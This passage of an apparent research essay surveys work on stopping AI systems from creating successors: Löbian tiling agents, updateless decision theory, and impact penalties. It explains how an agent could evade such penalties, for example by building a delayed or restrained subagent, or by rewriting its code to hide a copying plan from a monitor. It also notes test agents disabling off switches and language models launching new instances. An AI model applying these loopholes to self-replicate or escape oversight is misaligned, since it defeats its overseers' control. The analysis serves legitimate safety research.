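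The main drawback is that k does not refer to anything in the agent's world. The agent can prove that its child is safe for k steps, but it cannot find out how many steps that is. People outside the system can see that the proof works for every value of k, but the agent cannot conclude this within its own theory.

MIRI's *New paper* describes how Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement a version of this method in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs. They ran into difficulties that had not been obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object.

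Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two methods clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. His own method replaces truth with assertibility, where a statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, but it has no rule that whatever is assertible is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

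In Weaver's method, the first agent acts if it can prove that the goal is assertible at level κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the statement of the goal. Its child uses level κ₂, the next agent uses κ₃, and each level is one less than the level before. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever like this, but any finite part of the sequence is possible, so the axioms are consistent. An agent of this kind establishes only that its child's success is assertible to some unspecified degree, not that the child will achieve the goal.

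### Too much trust and the postponed button

Fallenstein and Soares moved the problem to agents that are part of their environment, as in Orseau and Ring's model. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester" that proposes better actions. The suggester can be any program, and nobody has to trust it, because it must supply a proof that its action is worth at least as much as the fallback, and a simple verifier checks that proof.

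As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action also determines which program the agent runs next, so keeping the same code is a choice too. A parent that replaces itself with a child and an agent that continues unchanged must both reason about a future agent that uses T, so both face the Löbian obstacle, as does the Gödel machine.

Giving the agent an axiom that its future proofs will be correct makes its theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what can go wrong with what they call the procrastination paradox, which does not rely on the details of formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal will be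 achieved, so the agent concludes that waiting is safe. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it cannot prove that its future self's proof would be correct. It therefore cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. A workaround for the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. *Vingean Reflection* reports that parametric polymorphism and a modified version of the endless chain each solve both problems, although researchers do not regard either as the final answer.

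### Using the obstacle as a ban

A designer who wanted an AI to have no successors could start it with T₀ and leave out the workarounds. The AI would then be unable to prove that a successor like itself was safe. One advantage over the definitions of copying, running and agency is that nobody would have to define a successor.

The obstacle prevents the AI from relying on a child to achieve its goal, but not from making one. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at least once. The AI can press the button and then start a thousand copies of itself. It can prove that this achieves the goal, since nothing the copies do can undo the first press. The proof doesn't require the copies to be safe in any other respect.

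Even when the goal does depend on the child, the AI can build machines simple enough to check one action at a time. For example, a gate controller might use a water gauge with 100 possible readings and give a fixed response to each. The AI can check all 100 responses and prove that each is safe. It does not need to prove that T is sound, because the controller does not act on proofs. The AI could build any number of these controllers. It could also approve a more complicated child if it had enough time to work out everything the child would do.

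Weaver describes an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved an action safe, the agent cannot act on the report, because it cannot prove that whatever the assistant proves is true. But it can ask for the proof and check every line. To deal with the problem of successors, Weaver suggests that the agent let the assistant prove theorems but forbid it to act. This does not satisfy an avoidance constraint, because the assistant is still a subagent and may be as intelligent as the agent that built it.

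A child can also use a theory that is weaker than T₀ but still very strong. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove that any finite set of them is provably consistent in ZFC. Consistency is enough for a goal like the dam's, so an AI that uses ZFC could in principle approve a child that uses only the ZFC axioms shorter than a million symbols. This restriction would not affect a child whose memory has no room for longer axioms.

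That child could have descendants as well. The proof that one finite set of axioms is consistent uses only finitely many axioms, so a larger finite set can prove a smaller one consistent. A designer, or the AI, could arrange a thousand such sets in order of size, all weaker than ZFC. The proofs might be too long for a real machine to find, but this is a practical limit and not a consequence of Löb's theorem. PA also proves its finite parts consistent, so replacing ZFC with PA would not close the gap. A theory weak enough to close it would probably be too weak to prove much about a dam.

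An AI that uses ZFC could even adopt a workaround without its designer's help, because the argument that the axioms of parametric polymorphism are true for every k uses only ordinary mathematics. If the child's theory consists of PA and those axioms, the AI can use ZFC to prove that everything the child proves is true for every k. The AI can then approve the child, which can approve others with the same theory, and so on forever. This works even though Löb's theorem stops the AI from trusting ZFC, because the child's theory is weaker than ZFC.

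The obstacle does block an AI from relying on its own future decisions. An AI that has to keep a dam safe for years must make a new decision every day. Before it acts today, it must prove that the dam will never overflow, which depends on what it does tomorrow. Tomorrow it will still be an agent that acts on proofs in T, so it has the same difficulty as a parent agent with a child. It might be able to approve only actions that permanently prevent an overflow, such as draining the reservoir. The workarounds that would let it operate normally would also let it approve successors.

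All of this assumes an AI that acts only on proofs. MIRI concedes in its abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the paper's content was far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Nobody could use that method in practice, he argued, but anyone unable to describe it would be confused about chess. One commenter replied that there were so many possible models of AI that work on any single one was unlikely to matter.

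The comparison with chess is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not help a designer who wants a ban. The language models that launched new instances in the Fudan and Shanghai tests did not first prove that the instances would be safe. The obstacle would restrain such a model only if a separate verifier blocked every action that lacked a proof of safety. A designer with such a verifier could enforce the ban directly by requiring a proof that each action creates no descendant. But the verifier would then need a definition of a descendant, and the obstacle was attractive mainly because it did not require one.

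## Agents that trust their successors without proof

Most decisions rest on estimates, so a realistic agent would judge a possible successor by its expected results rather than wait for proof that it is safe. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noticed that the Löbian obstacle does not constrain an agent that reasons this way. Building on this observation, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several theorems about when an agent will keep its own design. Under its assumptions, the agent has no reason to replace itself with a different design, but the theorems do not cover making a second agent.

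### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if this theory proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. Armstrong asked whether the theorem still holds if "gives a probability of at least 0.9 to" replaces "proves". This version fails when P is 0 = 1. A theory that can prove its probabilities follow the usual rules can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if this theory gives a probability of at least 0.9 to 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false, even though the theory can disprove 0 = 1.

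The usual proof of the theorem fails because the theory leaves slight uncertainty about its own probabilities. If it assigns a statement a probability of 0.9, it can assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that this value is at least 0.899, but it cannot assign as high a probability to the claim that the value is exactly 0.9. The gap can be arbitrarily small, but any gap is enough to block the proof.

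Armstrong concluded that identical agents of this kind could trust each other to within a tiny margin, with no loss of strength from one generation to the next. The agents would need probabilities that a computer can calculate. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement of the underlying theory, says that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone provides a computable version and shows how a self-modifying agent would use it.

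### Choosing a policy in advance

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to change the second. A design tiles if an agent with that design always trusts itself at later times. This requires less than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, in which a parent had to approve the construction of a child.

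Many designs fail even this weaker test. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories of rational choice, both recommend refusing to pay after heads, because by then paying only loses $10. But before the coin lands, an agent that follows either theory can compare itself with a replacement that would pay:

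- Keeping its present design is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = $0.
- Installing the replacement is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45.

The agent would accept the replacement at any price below $45, so its design does not tile.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. It compares actions using its prior, the probabilities it started with, even after it has seen the coin. It already pays the $10, so it gains nothing from the replacement.

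Updateless decision theory (UDT) has two versions. An agent using UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility. An agent using UDT 1.0 picks only the best response to its present observation and treats its other choices as uncertain facts.

In another thought experiment, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.1 agent presses green both times. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its other choice is green, it values green at 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red at 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red.

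If the agent could rewire itself in the first round so that it had to press green in the second, pressing green and rewiring would be worth $10. The agent would do this, so UDT 1.0 does not tile when its choices have to be coordinated.

### What the theorems assume

For UDT 1.1, a self-modifying policy is never strictly better than every policy without self-modification if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. To prove this, Demski and colleagues start with any policy that involves self-modification, such as one in which a robot rewires its circuits with a soldering iron. They then construct a second policy in which the robot only pretends to solder, and later chooses to do whatever the new wiring would have forced it to do. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they are equally good in a fair world.

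In a fair world, penalties can depend on which direction an agent walks, since it can choose another, but not on whether it is written in C++ or Python.

This assumption excludes some of the most common reasons for changing software. An agent would prefer a rewritten version that did the same things with less electricity, because that version would have higher utility. A tiling theorem is meant to protect only the agent's goals and way of making decisions. The new version might keep both, but a strict ban on altered successors would still forbid it.

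UDT 1.1 also makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues wanted a result that respects the Vingean principle, so they turned to UDT 1.0. They first prove that UDT 1.0 tiles if, whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered individually. This condition rules out the button problem. They are dissatisfied with the result because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

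Their main theorem has the agent reason about how it will decide. Consider the dam again. Today the agent can inspect the walls or open its own control panel. Tomorrow there will be a flood, and it will open either the left gate or the right gate. The outcomes have these utilities:

| Today's action | Left gate tomorrow | Right gate tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the walls | 5 | 9 |
| Open the panel and change nothing | 4.5 | 8.5 |

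With the panel open, the agent could also rewire itself so that it must open the right gate tomorrow, but the proof shows why it doesn't need to.

1. By a version of the fairness assumption, rewiring is worth as much as opening the panel, changing nothing and opening the right gate anyway. That is 8.5.
2. If the right gate is going to open anyway, the agent can do better today by inspecting the walls, which gives 9.
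3. The best pair of actions is worth at least this much. Here it is also worth 9.
4. The agent is assumed to have faith in its own choices. If it knows only that tomorrow's action will be the one from the best pair, it still expects at least 9.
5. The agent is also certain that this action is the one that will look best when it considers tomorrow's choice separately.
6. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it knows that it will take whichever action looks best. Inspecting the walls is therefore worth at least 9 without any rewiring.

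The agent never has to know which gate it will open. The theorem also requires that each self-modification change the agent's response to only one other observation and force no further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this requirement, though perhaps not completely. A learning agent can never find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

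The fourth step is demanding for the agent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. If the dam agent thinks it has a 20% chance of opening the wrong gate, inspecting the walls is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. Rewiring is worth 8.5, so the agent rewires itself. An AI that knows it makes mistakes may therefore have a good reason to replace part of itself with something simpler and more reliable.

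### Agents that are still learning

The theorems also idealise the agent's knowledge of mathematics. A real agent has not worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, and its early beliefs may be close to arbitrary. An updateless agent would keep judging its actions by those early beliefs. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski accepts that having to supply a prior is a real drawback of UDT. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* similarly describes UDT as failing to learn in some senses.

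Demski and colleagues hope for an agent that acts as if it had learned whenever that benefits it. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased and the agent watches some practice flips first. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after those particular flips, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the chance of heads and pays unless the estimate is above 10/11. Nobody has yet worked out how to get similar behaviour from an agent that is learning mathematics.

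The manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes some progress by allowing the agent's faith in itself to be slightly wrong. If the agent undervalues its future choices by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. In the dam example, ε is 9 − 8.2 = 0.8, and rewiring looks better by 0.3. The manuscript then proves that a suitable learning agent's average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero over time.

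An average of zero is too weak for a strict ban, which a single replacement would break. An agent could strictly prefer to replace itself at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and still average zero. The version of the result that assumes least about the payoffs also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. If one of those actions starts a copy, the agent will sometimes start one just to learn what happens.

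In 2025 Demski also wrote a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) explains that the first paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects were certain, while the follow-up gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is more realistic, since an AI could damage itself with an ordinary typed command. But a command that starts a second agent on another machine need not disrupt the first.

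More recently, Demski has moved away from perfecting decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a MATS page for prospective research fellows, his current work models human science and AI progress as two learning processes to study when one should trust the other. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a project on this with Anson Berns and notes that the model omits updatelessness and self-fulfilling prophecies, among other things. The aim is to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI, which is a different question from whether the AI would build another one.

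### Replacing oneself and multiplying

An agent that tiles has no strict preference for becoming something else. Where the assumptions hold, this removes one motive for creating altered successors. The theorems still allow an agent to replace itself with a design that is exactly as good, but a small penalty for each change would prevent that.

Starting a copy is an ordinary action in this framework, as starting a helper program was for the chess AI. The theorems compare self-modifications with the best ordinary action available, so an agent that tiles will start a thousand copies if that is the best ordinary action.

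Tiling may even make copies more attractive, because an agent with good reason to trust its own future decisions has much the same reason to trust a copy that has its goals and decides in the same way. Suppose that a copy of the dam agent at a second dam would add 4 to the agent's utility if it worked as intended and subtract 10 if not. Making the copy is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10/14, or about 71%. An agent that is 60% confident expects to lose 1.6 (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6), so it does not make the copy. An agent that is 99% confident expects to gain 3.86, so it does.

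An agent's trust in its copy might not last if the two later learned different things. *Understanding Trust* suggests applying tiling to separate agents, but its theorems concern an agent's own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open the case of a successor that forms its beliefs separately. A designer cannot rely on the missing theorems to discourage copying, because an agent may trust its copies without proof.

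Updateless copies would also work together well. The two button presses could instead come from two copies in separate rooms, each told which room it is in. UDT 1.1 chooses one policy for both rooms, so both copies press green and earn the $10. Like the self-predicting twins of Meulemans and colleagues, they cooperate without bargaining, which makes a copy more useful to the agent that creates it.

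If a designer adds a penalty for creating descendants, the fairness assumption affects what form it should take. Punishing an agent for starting a copy is fair in the required sense, because the agent can choose not to start one. The tiling theorems can then still apply, and the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself to escape the penalty. A monitor that shut down any AI whose code contained a plan for copying would be unfair, because it would punish the AI for how it thinks. The AI could then benefit from rewriting its code to hide the plan from the monitor, while behaving exactly as before.

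Updatelessness could also give an AI a reason not to copy itself. *Coherent Care* discusses a puzzle in which Omega fills a large transparent box with money only if the agent, on seeing it full, would leave a smaller box of money behind. An updateless agent leaves the small box, because agents with that policy find the large one full.

Suppose that an AI's operators give it access to computers only if they predict that it will not use them to copy itself. Access is worth 100 to the AI, and copying would be worth another 10. An AI that updates will copy itself once it has access, because nothing it does then can change the prediction. An updateless AI compares whole policies, and never copying is worth 100. If the operators recognise 95% of would-be copiers, a policy of copying is worth only 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, so the AI refrains. But if copying would raise the total to 10,000, the policy of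 copying would be worth 500, and the AI would choose it.

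## Limiting an AI's influence instead of defining its descendants

A penalty for creating descendants needs a test for whether something is a descendant. Some researchers have tried to avoid needing such a test by penalising an AI for its total effect on the world. A helper that takes over data centres has a large effect whatever it is made of, so an AI that has to keep its effects small would have a reason not to create it. The AI could still make any number of helpers that have little effect.

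Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give such an AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much the impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success at the task can never make up for a very large impact. The hard part is defining R.

### A hypothetical rival

In 2015 Armstrong suggested measuring an AI's importance by imagining a second AI that wants as many staples as possible and expands through space to make them. The second AI would eventually either discover any other powerful agent in its path or find that its plans were going wrong. An agent that hid so well that it never affected those plans would have little influence on anything else either. So if the second AI could safely ignore the first, neither the first AI nor any subagent it has made can matter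 much.

Nobody has to build the expansionist, because the first AI only estimates what would happen if it existed. Let X be the event that switches on the first AI and Y the event that switches on the expansionist. If v is the number of staples, the importance of X is

|E(v | X) − E(v | not X)|,

which is how much knowing about X changes the expected number of staples. Armstrong sets two conditions. X must be far less important than Y, and its importance must be about the same whether or not Y happens.

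For example, suppose these are the expected numbers of staples, in trillions:

| | First AI off | First AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Expansionist off | 100 | 99 |
| Expansionist on | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

The first AI has an importance of 1 in both rows, and the expansionist has an importance of 999,900 in both columns, so the first AI meets both conditions. If it had released subagents that held half the expansionist's territory, the last entry and the first AI's importance would both be about 500,000. The second condition deals with subagents that would surrender to an expansionist but take over the world if there wasn't one. Such subagents would change only the top row.

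Armstrong sets out the assumptions behind the measure as a list of axioms. The main ones are:

- Designers can specify both AIs and the events that switch them on, and the first AI's code can refer to these specifications.
- Each AI can estimate how the other would behave.
- There is a broad class of goals that do not refer to the first AI. If the expansionist wanted staples when the first AI was on and paperclips when it was off, the first AI would seem very important for no good reason.
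- There is a universal measure of how important a fact is. Armstrong thought this was unlikely, so the example uses a substitute, the importance of the fact to a particular goal. The AI would then have to check every goal in the class.

The first assumption is less demanding than it looks because it requires examples of agents but no definition of an agent. People who can build a dangerous AI can presumably provide examples. Armstrong also considered comparing the AI's influence to a person's. Y would then be some unlikely event that kills a particular person, and the AI's influence would have to be about as small as that person's.

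The measure requires difficult predictions. The AI would have to work out how its own existence would affect the conquest of space, for every goal in a very large class. Armstrong described the idea as "still somewhat underdeveloped".

### Twenty billion questions

Another option is to compare the world with the AI to the world without it. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong proposed describing a world by a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Armstrong and Levinstein call this method "twenty billion questions". If V is a complete list of answers, the penalty is

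R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists. To make "not X" a real possibility, they send the signal that switches on the AI through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

An AI that controlled the world could set all these measurements to any values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that it could not gain that control without disturbing some of them.

Taken literally, the formula misses some large changes. Suppose there are a billion equally likely lists without the AI and a billion completely different ones with it. The probability of each list then differs by only one billionth, although the AI has changed everything. Adding up the differences would solve this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work.

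One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* worried that an AI might cause a disaster to undo a chaotic side effect of its own actions. Suppose an AI answers a mathematical question, the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out and destroys Florida to return the world to what it would have been. Another commenter replied that the penalty for impact depends on the AI's own beliefs. An AI that cannot predict which sneezes prevent hurricanes gives the hurricane the same probability whether or not it answers the question, so it sees no difference to correct.

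This seems right if the AI calculates the penalty once, before it acts. If it recalculated as it learned more, it might find that an expected storm had not arrived, which would give it a reason to build something powerful enough to replace the storm.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an action's impact by how much it changes what the agent could achieve. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and seizing the factory would help with many goals. An action that barely changes the agent's ability to pursue a varied set of goals therefore probably has little impact.

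The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never actually pursues. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the units don't matter. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

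The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested agents in small grid worlds with side effects to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck. They found that five random goals were enough, presumably because the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost anything. An earlier measure, relative reachability, counts only losses. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a state's reachability by how soon the agent could reach it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and an unreachable state scores 0.

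Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which gives a reward of 1 the first time it is pressed. With the same discount factor, an agent eight steps from the button values this goal at 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and an agent one step away values it at 0.90. Moving from the first position to the second therefore incurs a penalty of 0.47.

How this penalty applies depends on the baseline. The inaction baseline compares the present with a world where the agent has done nothing since the start, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.47 for every time step it spends next to the button. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that time step, so the agent receives a small penalty for each move towards the button, 0.47 in total, and none for standing still afterwards.

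Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because the inaction baseline can encourage an agent to undo its own work. In one of their examples, a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would be gone if the robot had done nothing, so the robot may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 10. Doing nothing now is worth 9, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should be 10. One solution is a rollout, which compares the outcomes after several more steps of doing nothing. In the tests, a version of the agent without rollouts disabled its off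 switch.

### A helper that costs nothing

In February 2020 Armstrong showed how an agent could avoid these penalties by building a subagent. The example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is a grid with the same red button, eight steps from the agent. The agent's goal is for somebody to press a blue button. A short corridor reaches the blue button in nine steps but passes right beside the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 steps and stays at least eight steps from the red button.

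If the penalty for getting closer is heavy, the agent takes the long way and values the blue button at 0.9²⁸ = 0.05. But robot parts lie next to the agent. If it can assemble a robot in five steps and send it down the short corridor, the robot presses the blue button at step 14, which is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23.

The robot passes within one step of the red button, but there is no penalty. The formula measures how soon the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent is still eight steps away. This works only if the agent gives up some control over the robot. If the robot took orders, the agent could tell it to turn and press the red button, so the agent's own value for the button would rise to 0.90.

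The agent also has to avoid a penalty for building the robot, and Armstrong's solution is to give it a program like this:

1. Watch what the agent does next. If it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, help or hinder it just enough that it does as well as it would have done without you. Taking yourself apart is one way to do this.
2. Otherwise, do as you please.

The penalty formula assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal, in which case the robot makes no difference. The agent never actually pursues that goal, so the robot can act without adding to the penalty. The agent should write the robot's program before finishing the robot, because a working robot that it could still program to do anything would increase its abilities.

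In an example from Armstrong's *Appendix*, certain squares along a corridor permanently give any robot that reaches them the power to teleport. The penalty makes the agent zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest of these squares, but its subagent walks straight onto one and can then teleport.

Armstrong admits that the building process is the part of the argument most open to criticism. A real agent would need many steps to build a subagent, and any of them might trigger the penalty. But the agent doesn't need to eliminate the penalty. Almost anything useful has some impact, and an intelligent subagent could fine-tune the agent's abilities far more precisely than its other actions could. Building one might then be the best way to reduce the penalty, in which case a measure meant to discourage descendants would give the AI a new reason to make one.

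### Which penalties still work

Once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the formula then compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this is true of every measure, including twenty billion questions. Under the inaction baseline, the results depend on the measure:

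| Measure | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Subagent removes the penalty | Penalty still works |
| Relative reachability | Subagent removes the penalty | Penalty still works |
| Attainable utility preservation | Subagent removes the penalty | Subagent removes most of the penalty |

The "twenty billion questions" approach still works when the agent creates a subagent, because it does not refer to the agent's abilities. A change in Shanghai's share prices counts the same whether the agent or a subagent caused it.

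Relative reachability still works when an agent creates a subagent, because it penalises only lost ability, and the two together can do at least as much as the agent alone. Suppose a state's reachability would have been 0.8 if the agent had never acted, and is now 0.5 for the agent alone and 0.7 for the pair. The agent's penalty is 0.3, while a penalty on the pair would be 0.1. Keeping the agent's penalty low therefore keeps the pair's low too.

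The same fact is a problem for the designer when the penalty is meant to limit gains in ability. When the robot is next to the red button, a penalty on the agent and robot together would be 0.47, but the agent's penalty is 0. If the robot were going to press the button, the agent could get that reward just by waiting, so the agent's value for the button would rise. The robot may therefore stand beside the button but not press it. In effect, the penalty now limits what the agent and its subagent actually do, rather than what the agent is able to do.

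Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses in an agent's power, so only the penalty on losses remains fully effective. A designer worried about powerful descendants would want the penalty on gains.

A commenter on the stepwise post objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without rollouts, which would show some of what the subagent does later. The commenter also suggested adding an auxiliary reward that any subagent would certainly earn, such as one for reaching any state other than the starting one. Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent creates the subagent, so the weaknesses of that baseline return. Moving a chair would also affect the extra reward, so it does not single out creating subagents for an especially large penalty.

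### The boulder

An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities in the penalty. The robot beside the red button could reach it in one step, so the agent's penalty would include the missing 0.47.

This again requires identifying subagents, which Armstrong thinks cannot be done in general. He adds that it may make no sense to ask what a subagent "could" do. The robot might have no brain and just roll straight ahead. The agent might instead use a boulder, if one rolling down the corridor would press the blue button. Calculating the extra penalty would then mean working out what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button. Armstrong sees no difference that a penalty could use between a boulder kept from turning by its momentum and a robot kept from turning by its program.

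Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent would distinguish the boulder from a robot that adapts, but not from one that follows a fixed route.

Another commenter thought the loophole existed because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the formula penalised the agent whenever anyone became better at achieving an auxiliary goal, the agent would have a reason to hold people back. To count subagents but not people, the formula would need a way to assign responsibility. The commenter compared this to deciding who is to blame when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, which depends partly on Carl's age. Someone replied that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact. That may be true of measuring impact in general, but a ban on descendants would still need a way to assign responsibility.

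### Evading the penalty without a subagent

Armstrong argues more generally that the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. Creating a subagent is a convenient way to do this, but not the only one. If the agent in the grid could lock its legs so that it was unable to turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself and pass right beside the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

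At the other extreme, the agent could build a machine around itself. The machine is designed to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives an order. The penalty applies to the agent inside, while the machine does what the agent would have done without the penalty. It is hard to say whether the machine is a subagent, a successor or the same agent in a new body. Even a perfect definition of a descendant would not fix the penalty, because an agent could use the same trick on itself.

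### Turner's reply

Later that month Turner proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, with no auxiliary goals. An agent seeks power because power helps it achieve its goal, so penalising any increase in that ability should remove the motive. It should also remove the reason to build Armstrong's robot, because the robot could keep the penalty at zero only by stopping the agent from getting better at achieving its own goal.

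After several adjustments, Turner's penalty is

λ · max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅)).

V is the most the agent can expect to achieve for its own goal from a given point, and Q(now, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally. The denominator is therefore the value lost by wasting a step. Turner included this denominator because V hardly changes for a very capable agent, which can already achieve nearly all of its goal.

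The chess AI from earlier can start a helper program that raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7. V is 7 after starting the helper and 6.8 after doing nothing for a step, because the AI can still start the helper at the next step. The difference is 0.2. Wasting a step lowers the value by 6.8 − 0.9 × 6.8 = 0.68, so the penalty is 0.2λ/0.68, or about 0.29λ. Playing alone is worth 5 and has no penalty, so the AI will not start the helper if λ is more than about 6.

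Armstrong also found a way round this by changing the timing. Suppose the helper waits one extra step before it starts to help. V after starting the helper is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, the same as after doing nothing. The penalty is therefore zero however large λ is, and the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.62, which is still much better than playing alone. In Armstrong's version, the subagent takes several turns to build, and it restrains its maker for one turn, but only if the maker finished it without a pause.

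Choosing λ is also difficult. An agent nine steps from the only button that matters to its goal is penalized about 1.1λ for nearly every step towards it, so it will set out only if λ is well below 0.1. Turner suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The new penalty did better than the old one in the test with the off switch. The agent resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less under the old penalty.

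Turner's change blocks the original trick, in which the subagent kept a separate goal's value steady. It does not stop a delayed helper, and an agent that does nothing still incurs no penalty, whatever its helper is doing. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis but expected the remaining problem to be a fixable design choice, as several earlier problems had been. Armstrong's examples suggest it is harder to fix, since the same weakness remained after a change in what the penalty measures.

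Turner has since added a note to the proposal calling it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals. On this view, rewards shape an AI during training, and the trained AI may not care about reward. Such an AI might never look for Armstrong's loophole, but it might not try to keep its impact low either.

### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs that combine an impact penalty with subagents mostly assume that the designer can already recognise a subagent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives its agent five separate goals in order of priority, the fourth of which is a form of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs. Starting a subagent is a labelled action called "spawn", and the description of the world lists all active subagents. All subagents inherit the agent's goals, so the paper doesn't rely on the impact penalty to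 control them. As with Cloudflare's framework, deleting the "spawn" action would prevent only the subagents that an agent creates through it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalises the creation of agents that would resist correction, but it takes the set of actions that create such agents as given and leaves a full definition to others. For the near future, it suggests a rough substitute: actions that train a neural network on a goal that would make the network resist correction. This substitute would not cover copying an existing network.

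More generally, impact measures need a good description of the state of the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that these measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

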